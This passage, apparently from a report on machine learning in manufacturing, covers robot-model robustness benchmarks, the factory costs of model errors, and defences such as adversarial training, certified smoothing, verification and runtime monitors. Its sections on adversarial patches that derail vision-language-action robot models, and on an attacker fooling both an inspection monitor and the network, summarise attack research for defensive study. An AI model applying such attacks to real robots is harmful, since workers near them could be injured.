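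The later account is more convincing because it draws on the video, but it was still preliminary. Police were examining the machine for defects and don't seem to have published a final result. They also said that early evidence pointed more to human error than to the machine, according to the Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*. But the man was there to test the robot, and a finding of human error wouldn't settle whether he had a safe way to do that.

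If the second official is right, the sensor correctly detected a box. The arm then moved although a person was within its reach, so a more accurate box detector would not have saved him. Cutting the power might have saved him, or a stop triggered by anyone entering the zone. OSHA's manual describes a very similar accident, in which a service worker cleaned a light sensor's reflector while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor signalled the robot to resume, and it struck the worker.

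### Moving the camera or changing the words

The Goseong robot followed simple rules. Newer vision-language-action models instead take camera images and a command such as "put the bowl on the plate" and output the arm's next movements. World-action models do the same but also learn how scenes change over time. Both could suit factories that switch products often, because nobody has to program each movement.

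Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with everyday objects. The best models now succeed almost every time, so *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varies seven aspects of the tasks, including the camera's position, the arm's starting position, the lighting and the wording of the instruction.

In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran six publicly released models on both versions without retraining them. The table gives the success rates of five of these models. The average covers all the changes except those to wording.

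| Model | Unaltered | Moved camera | Different starting position | Changed lighting | Changed wording | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5 / OpenPI | 96.5% | 70.6% | 75.1% | 96.8% | 86.0% | 85.3% |
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 97.9% | 57.0% | 68.4% | 93.7% | 91.1% | 78.8% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.1% | 40.2% | 55.6% | 94.5% | 89.0% | 73.9% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 97.9% | 64.4% | 38.4% | 94.9% | 83.9% | 75.1% |
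| FastWAM | 96.6% | 44.7% | 72.0% | 94.2% | 67.0% | 70.7% |

The models score almost the same on the unaltered test, and a buyer who relied on it would pick Xiaomi's, which loses more than half of its successes when the camera moves. The team considers only the results for OpenPI, GR00T and FastWAM reliable enough for strict comparison, but even those three differ by almost 15 points on altered scenes and by less than 1.5 on unaltered ones. The benchmark contains no factory tasks, and "Industrial" in its name refers to the companies that released the models.

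Geometry partly explains why the camera matters so much. If a model has learned that an object in the middle of the image is straight ahead, turning the camera by 5 degrees shifts its estimate of the object's position by about 9 centimetres at a distance of one metre, enough for a gripper to miss a cup completely. Different lighting changes the colours in the image but not where the object appears.

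Other models mostly show the same weakness. The model in *RoboSeed* (2026) succeeded 96.8% of the time on unaltered scenes, but 65.7% with a moved camera and 60.8% with a different starting position. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a model whose success rate fell by less than 2 points when the lighting, background or sensor noise changed, but fell to 9.8% when the camera was moved. The model in *Leap-VLA* (2026) was weakest under extreme lighting and on new table surfaces, so changes in appearance may not be harmless for every model.

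A good score on reworded instructions also doesn't prove that a model understands them. Rewording keeps the task the same, so a model that ignored the words and relied on the scene would pass. When the *Leap-VLA* model was given an instruction for a different task in a familiar scene, its typical failure was to carry out the task it had learned there. Such a robot might pick up a tray that a worker had told it to leave alone.

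### A patch under the object

An attacker can also disrupt these models with a printed pattern. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, designed a 25-centimetre square to lie under an object in simulated LIBERO scenes. Their method doesn't aim for a particular wrong movement. It compares the model's internal numbers just before they become movements, with and without the patch, and adjusts the colours to maximise the difference:

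D = 1 − (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

Here h is the list of numbers without the patch and h′ is the list with it. D is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The team optimised the patch on FastWAM, then used it in a transfer attack on other models, including LaWAM.

| Model | No patch | Random pattern | Optimised patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.3% | 32.5% |
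| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 36.8% |

On FastWAM, a random pattern caused more than half of the total loss, so a colourful new mat on a workbench might accidentally cause much of the same damage. On LaWAM, the random pattern did little harm. Most of the loss came from the optimisation, even though the attackers had built the patch on a different model. The attackers could also disrupt the handling of another object by moving the same patch under it.

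In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Xu, Koh and colleagues likewise raised failure rates in simulation without needing to know the model's architecture or which arm it controlled. They also proposed a defence that reduced the attack's effect.

These success rates are a poor guide to the risk of injury, because a task counts as failed whether the arm freezes, which may be safe, or swings towards a bystander. To estimate the danger, researchers would also have to record how fast the arm moved and how far it strayed during each failure, and whether a separate speed or distance limit would have stopped it.

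### Tests on real robots

Fewer tests have used physical robots, but they show that the problems aren't limited to simulation. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a robot had to put headphones on a stand with the camera in a position not used in training. A model trained in the ordinary way on several camera views succeeded in 5 of 30 attempts, and one trained to choose consistent movements across views succeeded in 14. With so few attempts, the second model's true success rate could be from about 30% to 64%. The second model also closed a laptop lid in all 30 attempts, probably because a lid is larger and its hinge guides the movement.

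*RobustVLA* (2025) found that small errors in a real robot's motion, such as those caused by a badly calibrated motor or a delayed signal, led to large failures later in the task. Training the model on the most harmful small errors made it more reliable. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested patches on real robots as well as in simulation. The attacker sees only the beginning of a task and has to design one fixed patch for the rest, but the patches still reduced success rates significantly.

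Unreliable robots can endanger people even if they never move towards anyone. Suppose a robot handles 1,000 parts a shift and a worker has to reach in after one failure in ten. The worker reaches in 3 times a shift at a success rate of 97%, and 25 times at 75%. Robots have killed people who were clearing jams and faults, so a moved camera could raise the risk just by bringing workers within reach more often.

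### How far the models meet factory requirements

*Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) applies 149 criteria for industrial use to 324 models that can handle objects. The criteria cover the models and what a factory needs around them, including safe operation, timely responses, robust perception and affordable integration. Even the highest-rated models met only a fraction of the criteria. Most models did well in only a few narrow areas, so one with strong perception might still lack evidence that it can respond in time.

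Kube and colleagues used language models to help make 48,276 judgements, one for each pair of model and criterion, and checked the method against experts' judgements. They describe the method as conservative, so some models may have missed criteria because their developers had not reported the relevant tests. Two of the three researchers work at Siemens, which sells factory automation and knows its requirements well, but also has a commercial interest in the field. The low scores don't rule out using these models behind a fence, where a dropped part does little harm. To let one work beside people, a factory would have to supply much of the missing safety evidence itself, for its own robot, tools and camera positions.

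## What a model error costs a factory

The cost of a model error often depends less on the number of bad parts than on how long the error goes unnoticed, because a factory that can't tell which parts are bad may have to check all of them. There are official figures for the general cost of breakdowns and defects, but almost none for losses caused by a learned model.

### What goes on the bill

Quality engineers separate internal failures, which the factory finds before a product leaves, from external failures, which reach the customer. *Quality Cost Deployment* (2026) counts scrap, rework and corrections to data among the internal ones. A model error can add to the bill in several ways:

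| Item | What the factory pays for | Usual cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scrap and rework | Material and labour in rejected parts | False rejects, missed machine faults |
| Re-inspection | People or machines that check parts again | False rejects, suspected escapes |
| Stoppage | Idle workers and machines | False alarms, missed machine faults |
| Late delivery | Express freight, contract penalties, lost orders | Stoppages, too many false rejects |
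| Warranty | Repairs and replacements for customers | Escapes |
| Recall | Contacting owners and repairing every suspect product | Escapes found late |
| Injury and liability | Compensation, fines and lawyers | Escapes in safety parts, robot errors |

The cost of a false reject depends on what happens to the part and how busy the line is. Suppose a part contains 20 euros of material and labour and sells for 60. If a person checks the rejected part and puts it back, the factory pays for a minute of that person's time. If the part is scrapped and the line has spare capacity, the factory loses 20 euros and makes another. But if the line is at full capacity and customers would buy every part, the factory loses 60 euros, because it can't make a replacement.

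An escape becomes more expensive as the factory adds more work to the part. *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (Erkinov, 2026) gives the example of woven carpet. If inspection finds a fault at the loom, the factory avoids gluing a backing onto material it would later reject.

A wrong decision about a process affects every part it makes. Before production starts, engineers often measure 20 to 50 parts to judge whether a process is accurate enough. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples*, note that approving a bad process can lead to product failures, warranty costs, recalls and broken contracts. Rejecting a good one can delay a launch, reduce output and send engineers looking for a problem that doesn't exist. Chance plays a large part near the limit, since a process that exactly meets the requirement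 passes only about half the time. If a learned model does the measuring and always reads slightly too small, measuring more parts won't correct the error.

### Breakdowns and defects in US factories

The most detailed official figures on US losses concern machine maintenance. Thomas and Weiss (2020), in *Economics of Manufacturing Machinery Maintenance*, surveyed manufacturers for NIST and scaled up the answers to all makers of separate items such as cars and machines, leaving out food, textiles and chemicals. They estimated these losses from preventable maintenance problems in 2016:

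| Loss | Estimate | 90% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Idle labour, machines, buildings and energy during stoppages | $18.1 billion | $9.4–29.5 billion |
| Defective products | $0.8 billion | $0.02–2.7 billion |
| Sales lost through delays and defects | $100.2 billion | $33.5–166.8 billion |

The cost of defects in this table looks low because it includes only the 2.1% of defects that manufacturers blamed on maintenance. The average defect rate was 1.2%, and 1.2% of the $3,213 billion of goods these industries shipped is about $39 billion. This rough figure covers defects from every cause, at their selling price, and is a better guide to the value of the parts that inspection systems have to catch.

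Lost sales make up five sixths of the total, but they overstate the harm to the economy because a factory that loses an order saves the material for it. Thomas and Weiss also note that some of the orders went to other US manufacturers.

The intervals are wide partly because the survey was small. Thomas and Weiss, in *Maintenance Costs and Advanced Maintenance Techniques in Manufacturing Machinery*, later reanalysed answers from 71 respondents to the same survey with a different method. Their average for all maintenance costs and losses, including ordinary repairs, was $222.0 billion a year, 15% higher than the earlier study's $193.6 billion.

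The survey also gives some idea of what a factory loses when a model that predicts breakdowns stops working. Plants that relied more on such predictions than on fixed maintenance schedules had 18.5% less unplanned downtime and 87.3% fewer defects. But each group contained only about 18 plants, and a well-run plant may be more likely both to buy a prediction system and to make good parts, so the predictions probably account for only part of the difference.

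### What a stopped line costs

Trade magazines often quote very high costs for an hour of downtime, but many of these estimates come from companies that sell ways to prevent it. Senseye, a vendor of predictive-maintenance software, put the cost in car plants at $1.3 million an hour, with an average of 29 lost hours a month, according to Assembly Magazine. *An Hour of Engineering Downtime Costs Facilities $50,000-Plus*, in Supply & Demand Chain Executive, reports that 52% of the people surveyed by SimuTech, a vendor of engineering simulation, put the cost of an hour of downtime at $50,000 or more.

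Senseye's estimate adds up to about $557 billion a year for car makers and their suppliers. NIST's *U.S. Production* puts the value that the entire US vehicle industry added in 2025 at $220.5 billion. Senseye's total seems to cover many countries, but it is still so large that it may include the full price of every delayed vehicle, even those that plants later built on overtime.

False alarms can be expensive even at SimuTech's lower figure of $50,000 an hour. A detector that takes a reading every three minutes and flags the top 1% of normal scores raises about five false alarms a day, even when it works as designed. If one alarm in ten led to a half-hour stop, the plant would lose an average of $12,500 a day.

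Erkinov describes a real carpet factory that planned to raise its output from 700,000 to 1 million square metres by installing more looms, without adding capacity for inspection and other later steps. The factory's project charter estimated that the resulting bottleneck would cost about 50,000 euros a day if nobody dealt with it. This estimate is not a loss from an AI error, because the camera system Erkinov proposes to speed up inspection is still only a design. However, an inspection model that ran too slowly or rejected too much good carpet could create a similar bottleneck.

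Erkinov doesn't break down the 50,000 euros. If the output target is for one year, the sum comes to 12 to 18 euros per square metre of carpet, depending on how many days a week the plant runs. That could be a large share of the carpet's price, so the charter's figure may include sales that the plant would have made anyway.

The 2025 shutdown of the British car maker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) shows how large a stoppage can become, though it was caused by a cyberattack, not a model error. JLR halted production on 1 September. Its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025), dated 23 September, extended the pause to 1 October while the company planned a phased restart. The halt lasted about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit that assesses cyberattacks, estimated the cost at £1.9 billion. It counted 5,000 affected businesses and expected full recovery only in January 2026, according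 to MCAC's *Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history* (2025).

Estimates of the loss vary a lot with what they include. Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'* reports that analysts put it at about £50 million a week, or about £250 million over five weeks. But according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*, JLR alone was to bear more than half of the £1.9 billion loss, or more than £950 million.

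Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss* says the centre counts lost business at the company and its suppliers, and the cost of responding to the attack and rebuilding computer systems. The slow restart after the five weeks probably added to the total. Multiplying a factory's weekly loss by the number of weeks could miss most of the cost.

A model error would rarely stop a car maker for that long, because staff can switch off the model and inspect parts by hand. But they can do this only if the factory still employs enough people who know how.

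### Thirty days unnoticed

An error that nobody notices can cost more than one that stops the line immediately. On the inspection line described earlier, which makes 10,000 parts a day, new lighting let through 9 extra defective parts a day at a cost of 500 euros each. Suppose that checking a part again costs 20 euros. These figures are illustrative. After T days, the cost takes one of two forms:

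cost if the factory can identify the bad parts = 9 · T · 500

cost if it has to check every part = 10,000 · T · 20

| Days before anyone notices | Extra bad parts | Cost of the escapes | Suspect parts | Cost of checking them all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | €4,500 | 10,000 | €200,000 |
| 7 | 63 | €31,500 | 70,000 | €1.4 million |
| 30 | 270 | €135,000 | 300,000 | €6 million |

After 30 days, the check costs 44 times as much as the escapes. The second formula doesn't contain the number of bad parts, so if a better model let through only 4 extra bad parts a day instead of 9, all 300,000 parts would still be suspect and the check would still cost 6 million euros. Noticing the error in half the time would halve both costs.

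The factory doesn't always have to check every part. If a full check costs 6 million euros and finds 270 bad parts, the factory pays about 22,000 euros for each one. If a bad part that reaches a customer costs only 500 euros, it is cheaper to skip the check and pay the claims. But the factory may have to check every part if it makes a brake component that could fail and kill someone, or if a customer insists.

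Delay also gives the parts time to reach customers, where they cost more to check. Suppose finished parts stay in the factory's own warehouse for five days, where checking one costs 2 euros. If someone notices the error on day five, the check costs 100,000 euros. On day 30, the factory has 50,000 suspect parts in its warehouse and 250,000 with customers, and checking them all costs 5.1 million euros, about 50 times as much for a delay six times as long.

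A recent car recall followed the same pattern, though AI was not involved. Hyundai recalled 143,472 Santa Fe SUVs because their rear-view cameras could fail, but estimated that only about 1% had the defect, according to Car Dealership Guy's *Hyundai is recalling over 140k Santa Fe SUVs* (2025). A supplier had assembled the cameras' wiring without a standard procedure.

The plant built the recalled cars between December 2023 and January 2025. Warranty claims drew attention to the cameras, and Hyundai's engineers tested 21 of them from March to June 2025, AutoInformed reports. The company received the final inspection report in late September.

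Good records can shrink a suspect batch. If the factory has stored an image of every part under its serial number, it can run a corrected model on the old images and check only the parts that now look doubtful. If that is 3% of the 300,000 parts, the check costs 180,000 euros instead of 6 million. This doesn't work if the new lighting hid the cracks, because the stored images won't show them either.

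A cheap daily test can also shorten the delay. Suppose the factory sends 20 parts with known defects past the camera every morning and investigates if the model misses three or more. A model that still catches 98% of defects will fail this test on about 0.7% of days, or two or three times a year. A model that has dropped to 80% has a 79% chance of failing on the first morning. But the known defects have to resemble those that the model now misses, or the test will give false reassurance.

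### One model in twenty plants

Suppose a company uses the same inspection model in all 20 of its plants, and each plant has a 5% chance a year of an error that costs 6 million euros. The errors occur independently if their causes are separate, such as lamps that fade at different times, but they all occur together if the only cause is a faulty update sent to every plant.

| | Separate causes | One shared cause |
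| --- | --- | --- |
| Average loss per year | €6 million | €6 million |
| Chance of any loss in a year | 64% | 5% |
| Chance of losing €30 million or more in a year | 0.3% | 5% |
| Loss if every plant has the error | €120 million, but almost impossible | €120 million, about once in 20 years |

The average is the same in both columns, but a company that could survive losing 12 million euros in a bad year might not survive losing 120 million. Its history could also be misleading, because with one shared cause the company has a 60% chance of going ten years without any loss.

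Even the average is probably too low when errors share a cause, because simultaneous errors cost more than separate ones. When one plant stops, another can often make the missing parts, but not if it has the same problem. Companies that check suspect parts would also have 20 urgent jobs at once. If competitors bought the same model, customers might find no other supplier ready to take over their orders.

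Real companies fall between these extremes. A blind spot in the training data or a bad update affects every plant, but a slipped camera mount affects only one line. Chigullapally and colleagues point out that updating industrial equipment often means stopping production, so plants delay updates or skip them. They discuss this as a security problem, because old flaws stay in place longer. It also happens to prevent a faulty update from reaching every plant on the same day.

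An average can hide the same kind of clustering within a single plant. A model that catches 98% of defects for eleven months and 80% for one month averages 96.5%. On a line with 50 defective parts a day, it misses about 635 over the year, about as many as a model that catches 96.5% every day. The factory can budget for steady misses as a normal warranty cost, but the bad month makes 300,000 parts suspect at once.

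### Who pays

Contracts pass much of the cost along the supply chain. Car makers commonly require a supplier to replace defective parts, pay for sorting out the bad ones and contribute to the cost of a recall. The supplier may then try to recover the money from the seller of its inspection software, but software contracts typically exclude lost profits and cap the seller's liability, often at about a year's fees. With such a cap, if the software costs 100,000 euros a year, the supplier would recover at most about 100,000 of the 6 million. A guaranteed detection rate may not help if the contract requires a test only at installation, because the model could pass that test and fail later under new lamps.

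Insurance often leaves gaps as well. Product liability policies usually cover injuries and damage to other people's property, but not the cost of replacing or recalling the faulty product. Insurers sell separate cover for that. Insurance against lost production traditionally requires physical damage, such as a fire. Cyber policies cover attacks and sometimes computer failures, but a model that starts to miss cracks may not count as either, because the computer still works and nobody has attacked it.

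The cause of an error can matter more to an insurer than the result. A factory may have a claim under its cyber policy if an attacker poisons the labels in its training data, but may have none if a careless labeller makes the same mistakes, even though the defective parts are identical. Some insurers offer cover that pays when a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. A shared model is a serious problem for these insurers because one bad update could lead to claims from many customers in the same month.

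In the United States, workers' compensation generally pays for an injured worker's treatment and part of their lost wages regardless of fault, so it makes little difference to the claim whether a model or a loose bolt caused the injury. Thomas and Weiss associate only about 16 injuries per million employees with maintenance problems in 2016. Such injuries are a small part of the national cost, though a single death can cost a company more than it loses to scrap in a year.

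### Why so few losses are public

Very few public records connect a loss in production with a learned model. One is *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026), an entry in an online monitor of AI incidents run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The monitor collects press articles, and an AI system writes its explanations of why a case counts as an incident. The entry suggests that Ford relied too heavily on automated quality control. It lists the harm as physical, economic and reputational, without giving amounts. It is weak evidence of how much the model's errors cost, because recalls can have several causes.

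Factories generally have no duty to publish such losses. Car makers must report safety defects in cars they have sold, but a parts factory doesn't have to tell the public that it scrapped good parts for a month because of a model error. It also has good reason to keep quiet, since the news could worry customers and help competitors. Settlements with customers or software vendors are often confidential.

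Factories also tend to blame something other than the model. When an inspection model passes a cracked part, engineers look for the cause of the crack and may find a worn tool. The factory then records a tooling problem, although the model also failed. Hyundai's recall similarly attributes the defect to a supplier's wiring, which explains why the cars' cameras fail but not why later checks passed the cars.

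Many companies don't know the full cost of poor quality. *Revisiting cost of poor quality in the digital era* surveyed 175 people and found that organisations often measure this cost only in selected departments, and that many struggled to express it as a share of sales. NIST's *Inadequate Modeling Data Costs Billions to US Manufacturers* states that the rate and cause of defective products are not tracked nationally.

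The cases that become public are therefore likely to be those that end in a recall, a lawsuit or a death. A factory may not notice a month of unnecessary scrap, and if it does, the loss stays in its own accounts.

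## Making models harder to fool and containing their errors

A maker can harden a model so that it errs less often, or contain its errors so that a wrong output doesn't lead to a wrong action. Research on hardening has produced precise measurements and mathematical guarantees, but mostly for small changes to digital images. Containment can also work against unforeseen errors, though far fewer published figures show how well it works.

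### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights until its average loss on the training examples is small. Adversarial training instead minimises the largest loss that an attacker could cause near each example. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as:

minimise over w: E[ max over d of L(w, x + d, y) ], with every element of d between −e and +e

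Here w stands for the weights, and the other symbols mean the same as in the gradient-sign attack. Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a large network, so the team approximated it. Their program takes a small gradient-sign step, trims any change that exceeds e, and repeats. The network then learns from the altered image with its correct label. With three attack steps per image, training takes roughly four times as much computation as usual.

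This works only if the attack comes close to the true maximum loss. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and always reached similar losses. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that other gradient attacks won't do much better. Their network correctly classified 46% of altered images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

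The best result on CIFAR-10 has since risen to about 75%. RobustBench, a public ranking of hardened models, tests them with a fixed set of attacks, some of which don't need to know the inside of the model. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the ranked models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design:

| Test images | Bound e | Most robust model, unaltered images | Same model, under attack | Average accuracy cost of hardening |
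| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, so these figures may miss later progress. Hardening lowers accuracy because the network has to ignore many faint cues that an ordinary network adds up. Each cue is slightly informative, but an attacker can reverse all of them with tiny changes.

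The average hardened ImageNet model gets 46.7% of attacked images right. If an ordinary model gets almost none right, hardening is worthwhile only when more than 8.5/(8.5 + 46.7), or about 15%, of images are under attack. This assumes that all errors are equally harmful. The same calculation for the simulated chemical plant gave a threshold of about a quarter.

Hardened models also don't necessarily classify images the way people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used pairs of hardened models to generate 1,008 images on which the two models confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people which of the two answers was right. On these images, 17 other hardened models agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% agreement between participants. The four models used to generate the images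 can't be fairly compared with people this way, because the two in each pair gave opposite answers by design and so their agreement had to average 50%.

### A test on laser welds

In some factories, hardening a model might improve normal inspection too. In *Improving Robustness of Defect Detection models using Adversarial-based Data Augmentation*, García, García and colleagues trained a defect detector on 5,000 images of faulty laser welds. They altered some training images so that the detector would miss the defects, and in one version they also added random noise. The scores below range from 0 to 1. A defect counts as found if the predicted box overlaps enough with the marked one.

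| Training | Normal images | Mildest corruption | Strongest corruption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, with flipped and rotated copies | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| With adversarial images | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| With adversarial images and noise | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.37 |

Training on adversarial images alone made normal detection slightly worse, and only the version with noise improved it. García and colleagues didn't test noise alone, so the noise may account for the entire improvement. They also tested simulated everyday disturbances rather than attacks. Every version did badly under the strongest disturbances, so a plant with poor lighting would probably gain more from better lighting than from this training.

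### A vote among noisy copies

A model that withstands one attack may still fail against a better one. The distilled network on the chemical plant, for example, resisted gradient attacks but failed against others. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change to the input within a stated limit can alter the model's output.

Randomised smoothing does this by voting. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and returns the model's most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the result can't change if the attacker moves the image by less than:

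R = (s/2) · (z(pA) − z(pB))

Here s is the noise level, pA and pB are the probabilities of the most common and second most common answers, and z is the inverse normal distribution function. With s = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the two z values are 2.33 and −2.33, so R is 1.16.

The proof is based on the model that is easiest to fool among all those that would produce these votes. This is a linear model whose boundary is perpendicular to the direction in which the attacker moves the image. If the attacker moves the image by a distance D, the winning answer's probability falls to Φ(z(pA) − D/s), where Φ is the normal distribution function. It stays above one half as long as D is less than s · z(pA), which equals R when there are only two possible answers. Ford and colleagues used the same relation to estimate the distance to a linear model's nearest error. With smoothing, the relation provides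 a guarantee for any model.

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. If an attacker spreads a distance of 1.16 evenly over them, each value changes by less than one of the 255 brightness steps. A sticker that turns 20 by 20 pixels from black to white changes the image by a distance of 34.6, about 30 times the guaranteed distance.

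More noise allows a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to classify. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues guaranteed correct answers for 49% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5, with 67% accuracy on unaltered pictures. At a radius of 1.0, these figures fell to 37% and 57%.

Voting is also slow. Certifying one ImageNet picture can take 100,000 runs of the model and about 110 seconds on one graphics card (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, *RRISE*, 2026). A car's camera that takes ten images a second would record 1,100 more in that time. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates the effect of the noise instead of sampling it, which makes certification nearly ten times faster.

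Park and colleagues trained a second network to predict the vote in a single run, and certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 points of the slow method's. But their guarantee is statistical and holds for images drawn from the same source as a calibration set. Altered or foggy images may not meet that condition.

### Covering the sticker

A guarantee better suited to stickers holds for any change an attacker makes within an area of limited size. PatchCleanser, a method from 2022, makes copies of the image and covers part of each with a blank square, called a mask, so that at least one mask hides the sticker wherever it is. Suppose a sticker makes a model read a 50 sign as 80. When a mask hides the sticker, the model reads 50, and it still reads 50 when a second mask covers another part of the sign. If the model reads a masked copy as 80, its reading changes to 50 once a second mask hides the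 sticker. The method can therefore identify 50 as the answer that stays the same under every second mask.

The guarantee requires the model to read the unaltered sign correctly under every pair of masks. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary models rarely can, because one mask may hide the digits that distinguish 30 from 80. The guarantee held for only 4.8% of signs with the larger model, and for no speed limit signs with the smaller one. Training the larger model on masked signs raised the share to 60.0%, while accuracy on unaltered signs fell from 96.1% to 93.7% with the defence on.

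Certifying a sign requires 666 runs of the model, or two thirds of a second if each run takes a millisecond. The guarantee applies to one square patch of up to 2.4% of the image, but the printed bars that fooled sign classifiers in an earlier test covered about 19% of the sign. Saxena and colleagues also used only digital patches and images already cropped to the sign.

A faster method, Lyu, Lin and colleagues' *CertMask* (2025), needs only one round of masks. It certified 75.5% of ImageNet pictures against a patch covering 2% of the picture, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. It arranges the masks so that exactly k of them hide any given patch. If the masked copies of a picture produce different answers, it returns the answer that appears exactly k times, or the majority answer if there is none. This rule seems to leave a gap, because if a patch fools all but one of the copies that still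 show it, the correct answer gets k + 1 votes and the wrong majority can win. PatchCleanser's guarantee therefore looks more convincing.

### Proving a property of the network

Formal verification calculates what a network can output for a whole set of inputs. A simple method passes ranges through the network layer by layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, show how this loses precision. If a and b each lie between −1 and 1, then a + b and a − b each lie between −2 and 2, and adding those two ranges gives −4 to 4. But the sum is 2a, which lies between −2 and 2. Over many layers, the ranges can become too wide to prove anything.

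Better methods keep track of how the values depend on each other. If that isn't enough, they split the problem into cases, for example according to whether a neuron is on or off. Fifty neurons that might be either on or off could require more than a million billion cases, so exact verification can take exponential time.

Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin verified a network with one very wide layer, whose weights took up 4 gigabytes. The calculation needed about 27 gigabytes on one graphics processor, or half as much on each of two. *Veriphi* (2026) tested a 105.8-million-parameter model that plans cargo for Airbus. It proved that the model's plans held up under 5% changes to the input for 4 of 10 problems, taking an average of 2.6 seconds per problem. This is impressive for a model that large, but the test didn't involve camera images.

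In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compared 13 tools for verifying neural networks that were entered in an annual competition. Each set of problems had a total time limit of six hours, or 3.6 minutes per problem for a set of 100. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, because a false proof is much worse than none. They also point out that many tools assume exact arithmetic, while real computers round. When a network's output is very close to its allowed limit, the result can therefore differ between the proof and the running network.

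Verification takes minutes per image, so a manufacturer can verify a sample of test images in the laboratory but not every image a car records. It also requires a mathematical definition of a correct answer. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) observes that if we had such a definition for the tasks we give to neural networks, we probably wouldn't need the networks. Nobody can define mathematically which grids of pixel values show a pedestrian, so researchers instead prove that the network's answer stays the same when the pixels change slightly.

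### Fog, a cone and a new alloy

Everyday changes are usually far larger than the ones these guarantees cover. Light fog mixes each pixel with grey:

x' = (1 − a) · x + a · g

Here g is the brightness of the fog and a is its share of the mixture. If a is 0.1 and the pixels differ from g by 0.3 on average, the average change is about 0.03, or almost 8/255. That is twice the bound in the ImageNet ranking. In a picture of 150,528 values, the total distance is at least 11.6, ten times the radius of 1.16.

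The guarantee is unsuitable for detecting distant traffic cones. A distant cone at the edge of a lane changes only a few hundred pixels, but it should also change the model's output. A driving model that provably ignored every small patch would ignore such cones too.

A new alloy with a shinier finish changes nearly every pixel in images of the part and may change which marks count as defects. Certified accuracy is measured on images of the old alloy, so it doesn't show whether the model is right about the new one. For changes like these, the manufacturer has to collect new examples or limit the damage when the model is wrong.

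### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A runtime monitor flags when a model's answer may be unreliable, without having to work out the right answer. In *SHIELD-PCB*, Ghosh, Roy and colleagues combined such a monitor with adversarial training for circuit-board inspection. Their monitor describes each image by a list of features and splits the feature values at random until the image is separated from the others. Unusual images are separated after only a few splits, and the monitor discards them.

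Ghosh and colleagues describe the monitor as at an early stage. They report high accuracy on the images the monitor kept, but that doesn't show how many altered images it let through or how many normal ones it discarded. Discarding an image also leaves a board uninspected, so the factory needs another way to check that board.

The monitor uses features based on the inspection network's design, so the two could fail on the same inputs. If the network gives a cracked board and an intact one almost the same features, the monitor will classify both as normal. An attacker who knows about the monitor can also search for a pattern that fools both the monitor and the network.

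Measured error rates exist for a few narrow checks. The check for pictures hidden in transparent image files, for example, missed 4.6% of altered images and flagged 3.2% of normal ones. A monitor's error rates at one site are also hard to apply to another, as Blakely found when detectors didn't match their simulator results on data from a real plant.

A false-alarm rate that is acceptable in a factory can be too high for a car. On a line that makes 10,000 parts a day, a rate of 1% means 100 extra checks a day, or 50 minutes of work at 30 seconds each. At the same rate, a monitor that checks ten camera images a second in a car would raise 360 false alarms an hour. Requiring three alarms in a row would cut this to about one every 28 hours if the alarms were independent. But a reflection that triggers the monitor in one image will probably trigger it in the next, so false alarms would be more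 frequent than that.

A useful test of a monitor counts how many of the model's errors it catches, rather than how many unusual images it flags. For example, a monitor might flag 95% of foggy images but only 20% of images with overturned lorries. If the model works well in fog but fails on the lorries, the monitor catches only about one in five of the model's errors.

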